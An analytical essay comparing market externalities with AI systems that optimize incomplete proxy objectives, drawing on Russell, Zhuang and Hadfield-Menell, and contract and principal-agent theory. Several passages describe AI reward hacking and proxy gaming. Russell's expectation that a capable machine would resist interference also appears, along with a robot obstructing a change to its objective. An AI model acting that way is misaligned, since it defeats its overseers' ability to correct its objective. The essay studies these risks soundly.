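# Externalities and unpriced goods as a precedent for AI systems that optimize incomplete objectives

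## What an externality is and why AI researchers cite it

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who are not party to it and is not reflected in its price. When a power station burns coal, people downwind breathe the smoke, and neither the station nor its customers pay them for it. Economists have studied externalities for more than a century, mostly in connection with pollution and the overuse of natural resources. More recently, some AI researchers have cited this work as a precedent. They worry about machines that very effectively pursue a measurable goal that leaves out something people value, and they see the market economy as an earlier example of the same problem.

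*Markets, efficiency, and public policy*, a unit of CORE Econ's economics textbook, introduces externalities with the example of a pesticide called chlordecone. Banana growers in Guadeloupe and Martinique sprayed it against the banana weevil. It was legal and saved them money. Water carried it into rivers and down to the coast, where it contaminated prawn farms, crab swamps and lobster grounds, and people who ate the fish fell ill. None of this showed up in the growers' accounts. The damage was external only because the plantations and the fisheries had different owners. CORE Econ points out that if one company had owned both, its managers would have weighed the extra bananas against the lost fish.

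Externalities can also be benefits. A firm that trains a worker who then leaves for a competitor has given the competitor something for nothing.

### Neighbouring terms

A public good, such as a weather forecast or national defence, is something one person can use without leaving less of it for others. Some economists also require that nobody can be kept from using it. CORE Econ treats that as a separate property, since a satellite channel can block viewers who do not pay even though an extra viewer would cost it nothing.

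Under open access, anyone may use a resource and nobody can be kept out. The term mainly describes the rules around a resource, not the resource itself. An ocean fishery with no limits on entry is under open access, but its fish are not a public good, because a cod caught by one boat can't be caught by another. The externality is the poorer fishing each boat leaves for the rest. Clean air over a city is a public good. If anyone may release smoke into it, it is also under open access, and the harm from each chimney is an externality. Both the fish in the sea and the air are "unpriced goods", a broader term for things people value but don't have to pay to use up.

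Not every loss to a bystander counts as a market failure. If city dwellers buy second homes in a village, house prices rise and young villagers may have to move away. Economists call an effect that works only through prices a pecuniary externality, a distinction that goes back to Jacob Viner in 1932. A villager who pays 10,000 more for a house loses what the seller gains, so the total is unchanged, even if the result is unfair. Smoke is different, because nobody receives the health that the neighbours lose. Gains and losses from price changes cancel out only when markets are reasonably complete. Where people cannot borrow or insure themselves, price changes can cause real waste as well. The same distinction applies to arguments about AI. A translator whose fees fall because software does the work more cheaply suffers a pecuniary loss, which may be painful, while a pedestrian hit by a badly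 programmed car suffers a real loss.

### A missing price

Economists single out real spillovers because of the first welfare theorem. It says that if everything people care about has a price, and no buyer or seller is large enough to move prices alone, then a competitive market is Pareto efficient, meaning that no rearrangement could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. The theorem does not cover fairness, and a market in which one family owns nearly everything can be Pareto efficient. It is still a strong result. Prices carry information about scarcity between people who never meet, and CORE Econ, following Friedrich Hayek, compares the market to a huge information-processing machine that nobody controls.

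The theorem also shows where to look when a market does waste something. Martinique had no market for clean water, so polluting the rivers cost the growers nothing. They responded to that zero price as reliably as they did to the prices of bananas and pesticide. An externality in this sense is a missing price. The same market incentives that lead people to economise on costly things also lead them to use up valuable things that are free.

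CORE Econ traces these missing prices to the lack of enforceable contracts. To charge for the damage, every fisherman would have needed an enforceable agreement with every plantation, covering the harm its pesticide did to his catch, and no court could have verified the amounts. Other harms cross national borders, where no single legal system can enforce a claim.

The idea of an externality is older than the term. In the 1880s Henry Sidgwick gave the example of lighthouses, which help ships that pay nothing towards them. In 1890 Alfred Marshall wrote of "external economies", the advantages a firm draws from the growth of the industry around it. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), his protégé Arthur Pigou built these observations into a general account of how private and social interests diverge, and proposed taxing activities whose harm to others is not reflected in prices. According to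 CORE Econ, economists and governments largely overlooked his proposed taxes until the 1960s.

### A factory and its neighbours

A numerical example shows how much a missing price can cost. Suppose a factory emits E units of smoke per year, with gains and losses measured in money. One more unit of emissions is worth 100 − E to the factory in extra output and avoided cleaning costs. This marginal benefit is nearly 100 for the earliest units and falls to zero when E reaches 100. Adding it up over all the units gives a total benefit of 100E − E²/2. The neighbours suffer total damage of E²/2, so the marginal damage, the harm from one more unit, is E. An extra unit therefore does more harm when there is already more smoke in the air.

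Because smoke has no price, the owner keeps emitting until another unit is worth nothing to the factory, which happens at 100 units. The best level for everyone together is where the value of another unit to the factory, 100 − E, equals its cost to the neighbours, E, so E = 50.

| Emissions | Benefit to the factory | Damage to neighbours | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 3,750 | 1,250 | 2,500 |
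| 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |

Going from 50 to 100 earns the factory another 1,250 and costs the neighbours another 3,750. At 100, the net benefit to society is zero, the same as if the factory had closed. It is exactly zero only because of the numbers chosen for this example. If the damage were half as large, E²/4, the net benefit at 100 would be 2,500, compared with a maximum of about 3,333 at roughly 67 units. The owner emits 100 in both cases, and would do so even if the neighbours' losses were ten times larger, because those losses don't affect the decision. The last unit emitted is worth almost nothing to the factory but costs the neighbours about 100.

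The best level is not zero, either. Fifty units of smoke remain, and so does 1,250 of damage.

CORE Econ's diagram of an imaginary island that uses a fictional pesticide shows the same pattern. At a market price of $400 a tonne, growers produce 80,000 tonnes of bananas, but the efficient amount is 38,000. On the real islands, however, growers could have used alternatives to chlordecone, so the missing price belonged on the chemical. A charge on bananas would have given them no reason to switch.

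### The comparison with AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, has drawn the comparison most directly. "Think of the fossil fuel industry as an AI system," he told John Thornhill of the *Financial Times*, in a column that the NZ Herald reprinted. People gave the industry the fixed objective of maximising its profit, Russell said, "and it has won". He called it "a machine that has human components but functions as a machine", and said it had "outwitted the rest of the human race". Thornhill writes that economists work out how to include external costs in prices, for example with carbon taxes, and that computer scientists will similarly have to build programs that account for a wider range of what people want.

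The remark draws on Russell's criticism of what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify an objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* argues that outside the laboratory people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly. Quanta Magazine (2020) reports his reasoning that nobody can include and correctly weight every goal, exception and caveat, or even know what the right ones are. So the machine gets a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for everything wanted by its principal, the person or group it is supposed to serve. Anything people value that the proxy leaves out is an omitted attribute. Russell's example from existing technology is software that selects social media content to maximise clicks. He argues that it will learn to make users more predictable in their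 clicking, which may be contributing to political extremism.

For the factory, profit is the proxy and clean air is the omitted attribute. Contracts omit the fishermen's losses for much the same reason that objectives omit some of what a principal cares about, because nobody can write down in advance everything that matters in a form that a court or a computer can apply. In both cases, harm can occur without ill will. The banana growers bore the fishermen none, and Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that a highly competent machine with an imperfectly specified objective is enough for catastrophe, even if the machine does not become conscious or invent goals.

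Russell credits the analogy with fossil fuel companies to Danny Hillis, a computer scientist and inventor. Hillis (2015), in *I Think, Therefore AI*, had described governments and corporations as constructions that people designed to serve the common good and that "developed goals of their own". Hillis (2019), in *Emergences*, went further and called corporations and nation states intelligences that already exceed individuals in some respects and that none of their founders, owners or employees control. Hillis doubts that a large corporation reliably pursues anybody's goal, including its shareholders', whereas Russell thinks the fossil fuel industry did what people set it up to do and the fault lay in the goal. The economics of externalities supports only Russell's version, since the factory owner does exactly what profit requires.

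In the discussion after Hillis's talk, the psychologist Alison Gopnik pointed out that if corporations and nation states are superhuman agents that arrived with industrialisation, then people have lived alongside such agents for a long time and, on average, have become healthier and had fewer accidents. She granted that people who had grazed sheep on common land were worse off. Hillis answered that the outcome depended on the balance of power, which technology might be tipping towards the corporations. Gopnik's point seems right as far as it goes, and the welfare theorem would explain part of it, since markets improve what people pay for. But some of the gain in health came from sewers and clean water that governments supplied.

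Russell's word "outwitted" also goes beyond the textbook externality, in which the factory owner merely disregards the neighbours. Russell expects a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective to acquire resources and defend itself against interference. Hillis sees a counterpart in corporate lobbying, where companies do better than individuals because they can track every detail of a bill. Plantation owners had some of this influence in the chlordecone case. The United States prohibited the chemical in 1976, but France waited until 1990 and then, under pressure from the owners, allowed them an exemption until 1993. According to the World Socialist Movement's summary of his 2021 Reith Lectures for the BBC, Russell called it silly to blame corporations, because "we're the ones who wrote the rules". That is in tension with his claim that an industry has outwitted everyone else, since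 an industry can do so partly by helping to write the rules.

AI companies can also cause externalities in the ordinary sense. Fortune (2026) quotes Russell at a summit in New Delhi accusing governments of letting private firms "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". In this case the firm itself imposes a risk on the public, as a factory does on its neighbours, whereas in the fossil fuel comparison the AI system takes the factory's place.

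### Three claims to test

The inference from markets to machines rests on three claims:

1. Markets degrade what they omit.
2. Correction comes late and only in part.
3. AI optimizers resemble markets in the respects that matter.

Theory supports the claim about degradation only when the omitted good competes with profit. In the factory example, emissions climb to 100 because smoke and profit rise together over that whole range. An omitted good that does not compete with profit may be unharmed or even improve. A company that sells insulation, for example, makes the air cleaner without intending to. We can learn how often the two compete only from records of actual air, water and fish stocks.

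The welfare theorem does not predict when an externality will be corrected. The French islands permitted the use of chlordecone for seventeen years after the United States prohibited it. CORE Econ expects the contamination to stay in the soil for 700 years, so even a complete ban could not undo the harm. However, textbook writers choose cases that went badly, so a single case from a textbook does not show how long the delay usually is.

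The analogy between markets and AI could fail even if markets have behaved as badly as critics say. An advanced AI system could be more dangerous than a firm, because firms consist of people who breathe the same air as everyone else, and firms depend on workers, customers and courts in ways that the system might not. It could also be easier to correct, because its designers can rewrite its objective or, as Russell proposes, build it to remain uncertain about what people want, so that it defers to them and lets them switch it off.

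## Models of an optimizer that leaves out part of what people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model in which omitted goods compete with whatever the optimizer is rewarded for. In the model, a human principal wants things, and a "robot" (any AI agent) does all the work.

### The model and its two theorems

The human cares about L attributes of the world and wants more of each, but can tell the robot about only J of them, where J is smaller than L. The robot's proxy objective rises with those J attributes and does not depend on the rest. Resources are limited, so once they are all in use, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot changes the world step by step until the proxy reaches its maximum, or forever if it has none.

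By Theorem 1, if this process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that this result "may not even be suboptimal". If output and clean air trade one for one without limit, and people value a unit of each equally, the robot can remove all the clean air and leave people exactly as well off as before. They get a unit of output for every unit of air they lose.

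Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which the robot will eventually push human utility down to any chosen level or below, however low that level is and whichever attributes the proxy includes. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than the chosen level. (In mathematical terms, the set of feasible states with at least that much utility is compact, meaning closed and bounded.) The one-for-one trade between output and air fails this condition. The second is that some omitted attribute has a low enough minimum that things can get very bad before the attribute reaches it. Conversely, if the first condition fails, there is some incomplete proxy that the robot can maximize while utility keeps returning to a fixed level.

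Extreme trades tend to be bad when each extra unit of something matters less to people than the last, or uses up more resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine these two effects in a ratio called sensitivity, the utility gained from a bit more of an attribute divided by the resources it takes. Under some technical assumptions, the condition holds if every attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows. Most ordinary goods seem to behave roughly like this.

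### Output and clean air

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with software that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100. If the proxy contains only revenue and engagement, total utility rises, flattens out and then falls.

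A market version needs only two attributes, output q and clean air a. Suppose they satisfy q² + a² = 100 and welfare is q + a. The economy starts with 6 units of output and 8 of clean air, and firms earn money only from output.

| Output q | Clean air a | Welfare q + a | Output gained per unit of air given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 14 | 1.33 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 | 1 |
| 8 | 6 | 14 | 0.75 |
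| 9 | 4.36 | 13.36 | 0.48 |
| 9.9 | 1.41 | 11.31 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

At first the reward raises welfare, to about 14.1, because the economy started with more clean air than was worth keeping given the output forgone. Welfare doesn't fall below its starting level until output passes 8, so anyone judging the arrangement by its early results would have approved of it. The trade becomes very poor near the end, when raising output from 9.9 to 10 units eliminates 1.4 units of clean air.

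Welfare falls no lower than 10 in this example because air quality can't go below zero. The unlimited losses in Theorem 2 require air quality to be able to fall further. Suppose output equals 10 − 2^a, where a is an index of air quality that can go negative. When the index is 0, output and welfare are both 9. At −10, output is 9.999 and welfare is about zero. At −100, output is barely higher and welfare is −90. Each drop in air quality still raises output slightly, so the robot keeps lowering the index, and only the index's floor limits how far welfare falls.

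### Too much pollution, or no clean air at all

The factory in the earlier example stopped at 100 units of smoke, a finite excess of pollution, as in the textbook externality, whereas the robot goes on until the clean air is gone. Yet the factory owner gave no weight to the neighbours' losses, just as the robot gives none to clean air, so indifference alone doesn't determine which outcome occurs.

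The results differ because Theorem 1 assumes that giving up more of the omitted good always frees something the optimizer can use. Beyond 100 units, dirtier air brought the factory no more profit. In the table, the gain from giving up air also shrinks, but it reaches zero only when no air is left. A modest private cost would change the result. If each unit of air that firms used up also cost them half a unit of output in fuel and labour, they would stop at about 8.9 units of output, with 4.5 units of air left, which is still too little. Real polluters do have such costs, since smoke generally comes from fuel that somebody paid for, so we should normally expect a single plant's excess pollution to be finite. A whole market can pollute more, because when one factory has no more use for the air, another can open nearby and gain almost as much from its first units of pollution as the first factory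 did.

It also matters whether output and the omitted good compete for the same resource. In the model they do, because everything draws on one constraint. In real markets the relationship varies, even within one firm. A shipowner who saves fuel also emits less soot, but fitting a filter to the funnel costs money, and no customer pays for it.

Whether people end up better off also depends on how long the optimization goes on. If the economy in the table had stopped at any point before 8 units of output, people would have been better off than at the start. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) contains a similar result for AI agents. Unless designers convey an astronomical amount of information about what they want, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes their proxy causes a catastrophe. If the agent's capabilities are limited tightly enough, however, some proxy still improves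 on the status quo.

One of the remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to let the human replace the proxy along the way. At the start of the example, output has the higher sensitivity, so the human should reward output. Once output and air are both at 7.07, the sensitivities are equal, and past that point the human should reward air. They prove that this kind of updating reliably improves matters if the robot wastes no resources and does not change the world too fast for people to react. A regulator therefore has to judge the speed of correction against the speed of the damage. The robot also must not obstruct the change of proxy, as the planters did when they won a three-year exemption from the chlordecone ban.

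### An older theory of neglected tasks

Economists had worked on much the same problem thirty years earlier, with employees instead of robots. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied employees who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is a plan to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Its opponents feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

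Holmstrom and Milgrom's clearest result concerns a contractor remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether the job is finished on time but not courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done with neither is worthless. The contractor finds an hour of hurrying as tiring as an hour of care. If the owner offers even a small bonus for punctuality, only hurrying earns extra money, so the contractor takes no care at all. The best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people like working up to a point, so a contractor on a fixed wage is willing to divide the hours as the owner prefers. The neglect caused by the bonus requires neither superhuman ability nor a long time.

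The result depends on the tasks being substitutes. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026), which places Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work in the same tradition, defines two tasks as substitutes if effort on one makes the other harder, and as complements if it makes the other easier. When the tasks are complements, Holmstrom and Milgrom find a stronger case for rewarding the measurable one, because the other benefits too. If effort on one task doesn't affect how hard the others are, and the errors in measuring the tasks are independent, the employer can set each reward separately.

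Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the theory to AI agents that divide a limited budget of computation among different qualities of their work. Their agent partly shares the principal's aims, so it gives some weight to qualities that nobody measures, but it still puts too little effort into them. If the first bit of effort on each quality is extremely productive, every quality gets some effort. Without that assumption, the agent may abandon some qualities. Wang and Huang describe their main axioms as undeniable, which is a strong claim for any model of behaviour, and they leave testing their predictions experimentally to future work.

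### What the mathematics can settle

All of these results are deductions, so if the world has the assumed structure, the loss follows without data to confirm it. They refute the idea that a better optimizer must serve people better as long as its goal is something they want, and they show which facts to look for. But a proof cannot establish whether making more steel leaves a steel town with less clean air, or how much clean air was left when using up more of it became costly for the mill.

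Fairly small changes to the assumptions also change the conclusion. Neth, cited in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), pointed out that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that leave some attributes out entirely. A proxy could be simpler than human values and still respond to all of them. This matters in the output-and-air example, where a proxy that gives air half its true weight leads to about 8.9 units of output and 4.5 of air. Welfare is then 13.4, compared with 10 when the proxy omits air.

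Cross and colleagues reply, in effect, that proxies of this broader kind can be catastrophic too. They describe a railway junction with two switches, which have four possible settings between them. An AI system could rate three of the settings exactly as its designers do and still rate the fourth, in which two trains collide, as the best. Such a system would pass any test that tolerates one disagreement in four. They prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but they don't establish how often real training would produce one.

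The results in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) vary just as much with the assumptions. The outcome depends on how often the gap between proxy and goal takes extreme values, compared with how often the goal does. If extreme gaps are relatively rare, optimizing the proxy hard remains useful, but as they become more common it becomes useless and then harmful. Most of this work studies a single optimizer in isolation, although *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models misaligned AI agents in an economy where wages adjust.

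### Gaps in contracts and gaps in objectives

The models assume that the proxy is incomplete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, use contract law to explain why it nearly always will be. A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Nobody writes such contracts, because people can't foresee every circumstance, thinking and drafting cost money, and courts can't verify everything. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. Similarly, designers of AI systems overlook side effects and have limited time, and nobody yet knows how to make a machine learn certain goals. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", so designers should plan for gaps instead of hoping to close them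 all.

Human contracts work tolerably well despite their gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use an example from Dario Amodei and colleagues, in which a robot is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room and knocks over a vase in its path because the reward function doesn't cover vases. A human mover whose contract doesn't cover vases either would walk around it. If she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or get a bad reputation, and she would probably feel guilty. Courts and social norms in effect fill the gap in her contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need some similar support from outside their reward functions. Programming in a fixed list of norms would not be enough, because the right action depends on the situation. For example, if the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients, the mover should probably disregard the vase.

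In a shorter version of the paper, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield separate the mover's ability to predict what her community would condemn from her ability to count that predicted condemnation against an action. Current language models, trained on huge amounts of human writing, can usually predict that people would dislike having their vases broken. It is much less certain that they reliably give that knowledge enough weight when a task rewards them for something else.

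Law and social norms constrain firms as they do the human mover. Firms' managers can be sued, and most of them can be shamed. The market's treatment of clean air therefore reflects the behavior of optimizers whose objectives courts and norms have already partly completed, and a machine without that help could do worse with the same proxy. But implied terms mainly protect the other party to a contract. The mover's employer can deduct the price of the vase from her pay, while the fishermen of Martinique had no contract with the plantations for a court to complete.

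## Mistaken objective or conflict between different people?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model contains only one human, so when the robot uses up the clean air, it harms the person who set its objective. When a factory pollutes, however, the owner wants profit and gets it, while the people downwind breathe the smoke. Pollution is therefore not obviously an example of an optimizer with a faulty objective.

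On what we can call the omission reading, pollution results from a mistaken objective. Society is the principal, and it lets firms pursue profit because profit usually comes from giving people what they want. But profit is an imperfect proxy for wellbeing, and pollution occurs where increasing profit reduces wellbeing. On the conflict reading, the factory is run for its owners, who never made clean air part of its objective. Nobody misstated an objective, and one group gained at another's expense.

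### Society as the principal

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) defends a general version of the omission reading. In its theory, a "regulator", meaning anything with an apparent goal, rewards or selects agents according to a proxy. In the opening example, French officials in Hanoi in 1902 wanted fewer rats and paid one cent for every tail. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but tailless rats soon appeared in the streets, and some people began to breed rats for the bounty. According to John and colleagues, pressure towards this kind of "proxy failure" arises whenever the reward matters to the agents and the system is complex enough that they can raise the proxy without serving the goal. The agents need not intend to cheat, and other forces may keep the failure small.

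They also apply the theory to markets, where companies are the agents, profit is the proxy and general prosperity is the goal. Environmental damage is then a proxy failure, and a tax on carbon dioxide repairs the proxy by adding the missing cost to prices.

Applied to pollution, the argument has three premises:

1. Society has a common aim, roughly the wellbeing of its members.
2. Society keeps the price system as a means to that aim.
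3. Prices leave out some of what the aim includes.

The claim about a common aim is doubtful because people disagree, and there may be no consistent way to combine their wishes. Suppose three residents vote on what to do about a smoky factory. Ana prefers closing it, then fitting a filter at public expense, then doing nothing. Ben prefers the filter, then doing nothing, then closure. Carla, who dislikes taxes, prefers doing nothing, then closure, then the filter. By two votes to one, closure beats the filter, the filter beats doing nothing, and doing nothing beats closure. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In 1950 Kenneth Arrow proved that any method of combining preferences that meets a few modest conditions has this kind of problem, unless one person dictates the result.

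*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) accepts these results but suggests that a weaker premise is enough. People who cannot agree on a complete ranking still agree on many of the most important choices, such as saving lives. The factory example from the first section shows how far such agreement might go. Cutting the smoke from 100 units to 50 costs the owner 1,250 and saves the neighbours 3,750, so if the neighbours paid the owner 2,000, everyone would be better off. They all have an interest in reaching 50 but no common interest in who pays, and the neighbours may reasonably feel that the owner should be paying them.

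In *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, Braganza (2018) infers that a competitive system, such as the price system, serves a shared goal from the fact that society maintains it at all. This inference is fairly safe for school tests, which some authority introduced for a stated reason, but less safe for markets, which developed over centuries without anyone commissioning them. A system can also last because the people who gain from it are powerful enough to keep it.

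The best argument for calling this a mistaken objective is that the state writes the law that sets firms' objectives. Corporate law lets investors pool their money and risk no more than they put in, and property law determines whether a neighbour can sue over smoke. Legislators could change these rules, so they share responsibility for what firms maximize. But the French planters' exemption from the chlordecone ban looks more like one side winning a dispute than a principal making a mistake.

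Few people deny that prices leave things out, but a sceptic can ask how much the omitted goods are worth to people who won't pay for them. Shoppers could often pay extra for products made more cleanly, and many don't. But they may still value clean air. One shopper's choice makes no noticeable difference to the air, whereas a law binds every producer, so someone can sensibly buy the cheap product and vote for a law requiring cleaner production. Votes are also imperfect evidence of what people value, since it is easy to support clean air without knowing what it would cost.

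Explaining the harm as something the objective left out seems plausible to me when the same people enjoy the benefits and suffer the harm, but strained when one group benefits and another is harmed, as on the French islands.

### One owner for everything

To help separate a conflict between people from a mistaken objective, we can imagine one owner who holds every affected interest, and so receives all the gains from an activity and bears all its harm. If the harm would end under this owner, it came from a conflict between people. If it would persist because nobody measures the good being harmed, it came from leaving that good out of the objective.

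Suppose the factory's owner also suffers everything the neighbours suffer. The owner then counts the damage and chooses the best level of smoke, 50 units instead of 100, so the downwind factory was a case of conflict between different people. The same logic applies to CORE Econ's remark about one company owning both the plantations and the fisheries, and to the economic theory of a fishery with a sole owner. But the owner has to take on the neighbours' interests, and buying their houses may not be enough to do that. If tenants don't know that smoke is making them ill, rents will not fall and their landlord will lose nothing.

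Now suppose one firm owns the mill, the houses and the clinic in a company town, and bears the full cost of its workers' illnesses. Its accounts record steel and coal, but nobody has worked out how much of the illness comes from smoke. The firm itself loses from this omission. If the accounts count half the damage, it emits about 67 units and gains about 2,220 a year, when it could have gained 2,500. If they count none, it emits 100 units and gains nothing.

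Many real cases are mixed. The table shows how much smoke the factory emits under each combination of ownership and measurement.

| | Half the damage measured | All the damage measured |
|---|---|---|
| Separate owners | 100 | 100 |
| One owner | 67 | 50 |

Better measurement doesn't reduce the excess while the owners are separate, because the factory's owner has no reason to act on it. Merging their interests removes two-thirds of the excess, and better measurement then removes the rest. How much of the excess is due to conflict and how much to omission therefore depends on which we change first. Conflict can also cause omissions. The banana growers, for example, had no commercial reason to study lobsters. Korinek and Balwit point out that someone whose activity harms others may not know about the harm and may have little incentive to find out.

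John and colleagues retell an anecdote, which they call apocryphal, in which a single owner's targets repeatedly omit something the owner wants. Soviet planners rewarded a factory for the number of nails it made and got millions of flimsy ones. When they rewarded weight instead, the factory made one gigantic nail. John and colleagues argue that competition limits such failures inside private firms, because a firm with foolish internal targets loses money and may go bankrupt. Competition does not protect outsiders in this way, and a firm that spends money to avoid harming its neighbours may lose business to one that doesn't. Markets should therefore be better at correcting omissions that hurt the firm than at correcting conflicts between the firm and outsiders.

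The test works less well for a person who harms their own later health. A smoker is a single owner in one sense, since the same person gets both the pleasure and the lung disease. If the smoker doesn't know the risk, that is an omission, but many people know it and smoke anyway. John and colleagues explain addiction as a proxy failure inside the brain, which uses dopamine as one of its signals of value. Addictive drugs raise the signal directly, without the benefits that normally come with it.

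One could say instead that the smoker at thirty and the patient at sixty have different interests and that the younger harms the older, which would make this a conflict between different people. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy held that people who take drugs show by doing so that they prefer to. John and colleagues say this view rules out a failure by assumption. The thought experiment can't settle which view is right, because we have to decide who counts as one owner before we can use it. Treating society as a single owner raises the same difficulty on a larger scale.

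### Direct and social alignment

Korinek and Balwit draw a similar distinction for AI. A system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of how it affects others. It is socially aligned if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects. The two differ because of externalities. If society had a complete set of preferences and operated the system itself, social alignment would reduce to direct alignment, which is the single-owner test in another form.

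Two of the paper's examples involve the same software. Mark builds a recommendation system to maximize engagement on a social network, and it increases political polarization. In one version, he is dismayed because he wanted engagement without polarization and specified too narrow a goal, which is a failure of direct alignment. In the other, he finds out and does not change course, which is a failure of social alignment. The software behaves identically in both versions, so inspecting it would not show which failure had occurred unless we also knew what Mark wanted.

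An omission can also become a conflict if the operator learns of the harm and carries on. After the United States banned chlordecone, for example, ignorance became a much weaker explanation for its continued use on the French islands.

Korinek and Balwit complain that many definitions of alignment blur this distinction. They cite Russell's definition, which concerns machines whose objectives are imperfectly aligned with "our own" without specifying who "we" are. The same ambiguity affects his comparison with the fossil fuel industry. The industry had the wrong objective only if "we" means everyone, because it largely did what its shareholders wanted.

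An AI system can cause externalities and still be socially aligned. A company's system may take customers from a rival, for example, and still be aligned, because most societies permit lawful competition that benefits consumers. Korinek and Balwit also count wage losses from automation among the externalities that society may want to address, although these losses are pecuniary.

### Three sources of misalignment

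*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) divides the value alignment problem into three axes. Misalignment on the objectives axis means that the system's formal goal fails to capture what its principal wants. LaCroix's example is software that predicts where crime will happen from arrest records. Arrests partly reflect where police already patrol, so the software sends police back to the same neighbourhoods. The principals axis concerns whose wishes count. LaCroix's example here is an algorithm that maximizes corporate profit at the expense of public welfare, which amounts to treating the problem as a conflict between different people.

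The information axis covers a case that the distinction between omission and conflict misses, in which a principal may have stated the goal correctly but cannot check what the agent is doing. In the company town, the mill manager might know that smoke is making workers ill but say nothing because the owner pays a bonus on recorded profit. The harm then persists even though the town has a single owner, as it would if nobody knew the smoke was harmful, but the owner needs an audit more than a medical study.

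LaCroix concludes that alignment is fundamentally a problem of governance rather than of engineering alone, and that it gets harder as systems become more general and affect more kinds of people. The second claim seems likely, since a wider group usually contains more disagreement. LaCroix suggests that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, was comparatively easy to align because its task was narrow and easy to formalize.

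The emphasis on governance is harder to assess. Someone does have to decide to count the sick workers in the company town, but once the firm knows the number, self-interest is enough to make it act. LaCroix also argues that for sufficiently complex goals it is impossible in principle to measure the degree of misalignment, because a reliable measure would let us build a better proxy. This seems too strong, since an inspector can often recognise that a river is badly polluted without being able to list everything that makes a river healthy.

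### How far the proxy theory reaches

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published John and colleagues' theory with short responses from other researchers. One response, *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems* (2024), objects that the theory is not fully general, and that whether a proxy "fails" or "succeeds" depends on how wide a view the observer takes. This is a serious problem for the omission reading of markets, because profit is a successful measure of what the factory does for its owners but not of what it does for the town. John and colleagues say they attribute goals to systems without conscious aims because it is a useful way to describe them. But if a market's goal is only a useful description, someone else can describe the same market as a way of making profits and find no failure in it.

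Other commentators accept more of the theory. In *Proxy failure in academia*, Watve (2024) argues that failures in universities have gone well beyond what John and colleagues describe, because different players worsen one another's proxies and outsiders exploit them. Since several parties are pursuing their own ends, this looks at least partly like conflict. In *Proxy failures in practice*, Kapeller, Pühringer and colleagues (2024) find the idea helpful for applied research as long as it does not obscure other harms that proxies cause.

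Braganza's own model is also hard to apply to the factory. It represents the proxy and the goal as two directions and measures how much pursuing the proxy helps by the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the directions coincide, 0 if they are at right angles, and negative if pursuing the proxy does harm. No single angle describes the factory's profit, because more profit goes with a higher total net benefit up to 50 units of smoke and a lower one beyond that.

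### Different remedies

If the problem is an omission, the objective needs better specification, so somebody has to discover the missing good, measure it and add it. Korinek and Balwit suggest impact assessments for AI, modelled on those that governments require before building a highway or an airport. This approach has limits. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, a later version of Braganza's work, points out that long-term results arrive too late to enter a measure on which people are already competing. Higgins, Gillett and colleagues (2024) use the case of psychology to argue that making a proxy easier to read can make it less faithful to its target. For example, a meter on a chimney is easy to check but doesn't show how much smoke people inhale.

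When people's interests conflict, specifying the objective better is not enough and may make things worse. If Mark doesn't care about polarization, software that serves his wishes more exactly will not reduce it. Resolving the conflict takes rules, taxes, rights to sue or a bargain between the parties, and somebody has to decide whose interests count. LaCroix recommends public consultation and democratic oversight for making that decision, but adds that even a fair procedure does not remove faulty proxies or hidden information.

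Some remedies address both problems. Korinek and Balwit favour imposing certain norms directly on AI systems as well as on their operators, because such norms would restrain an operator who doesn't care about others and guide a well-meaning one who lacks experience. A pollution tax similarly requires someone to measure the damage and someone with the authority to make the polluter pay. Sacco (2024) warns that economic policies based on inaccurate models of human motives will keep creating proxy failures of their own, so a tax meant to correct a proxy may also have to be revised.

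How people respond to a correction is some evidence of whether they had a mistaken objective or a conflict with other people. The firm in the company town would gain from an accurate study of its smoke, so it should be willing to pay for one. The French planters pressed to keep using chlordecone for three more years, which suggests a conflict.

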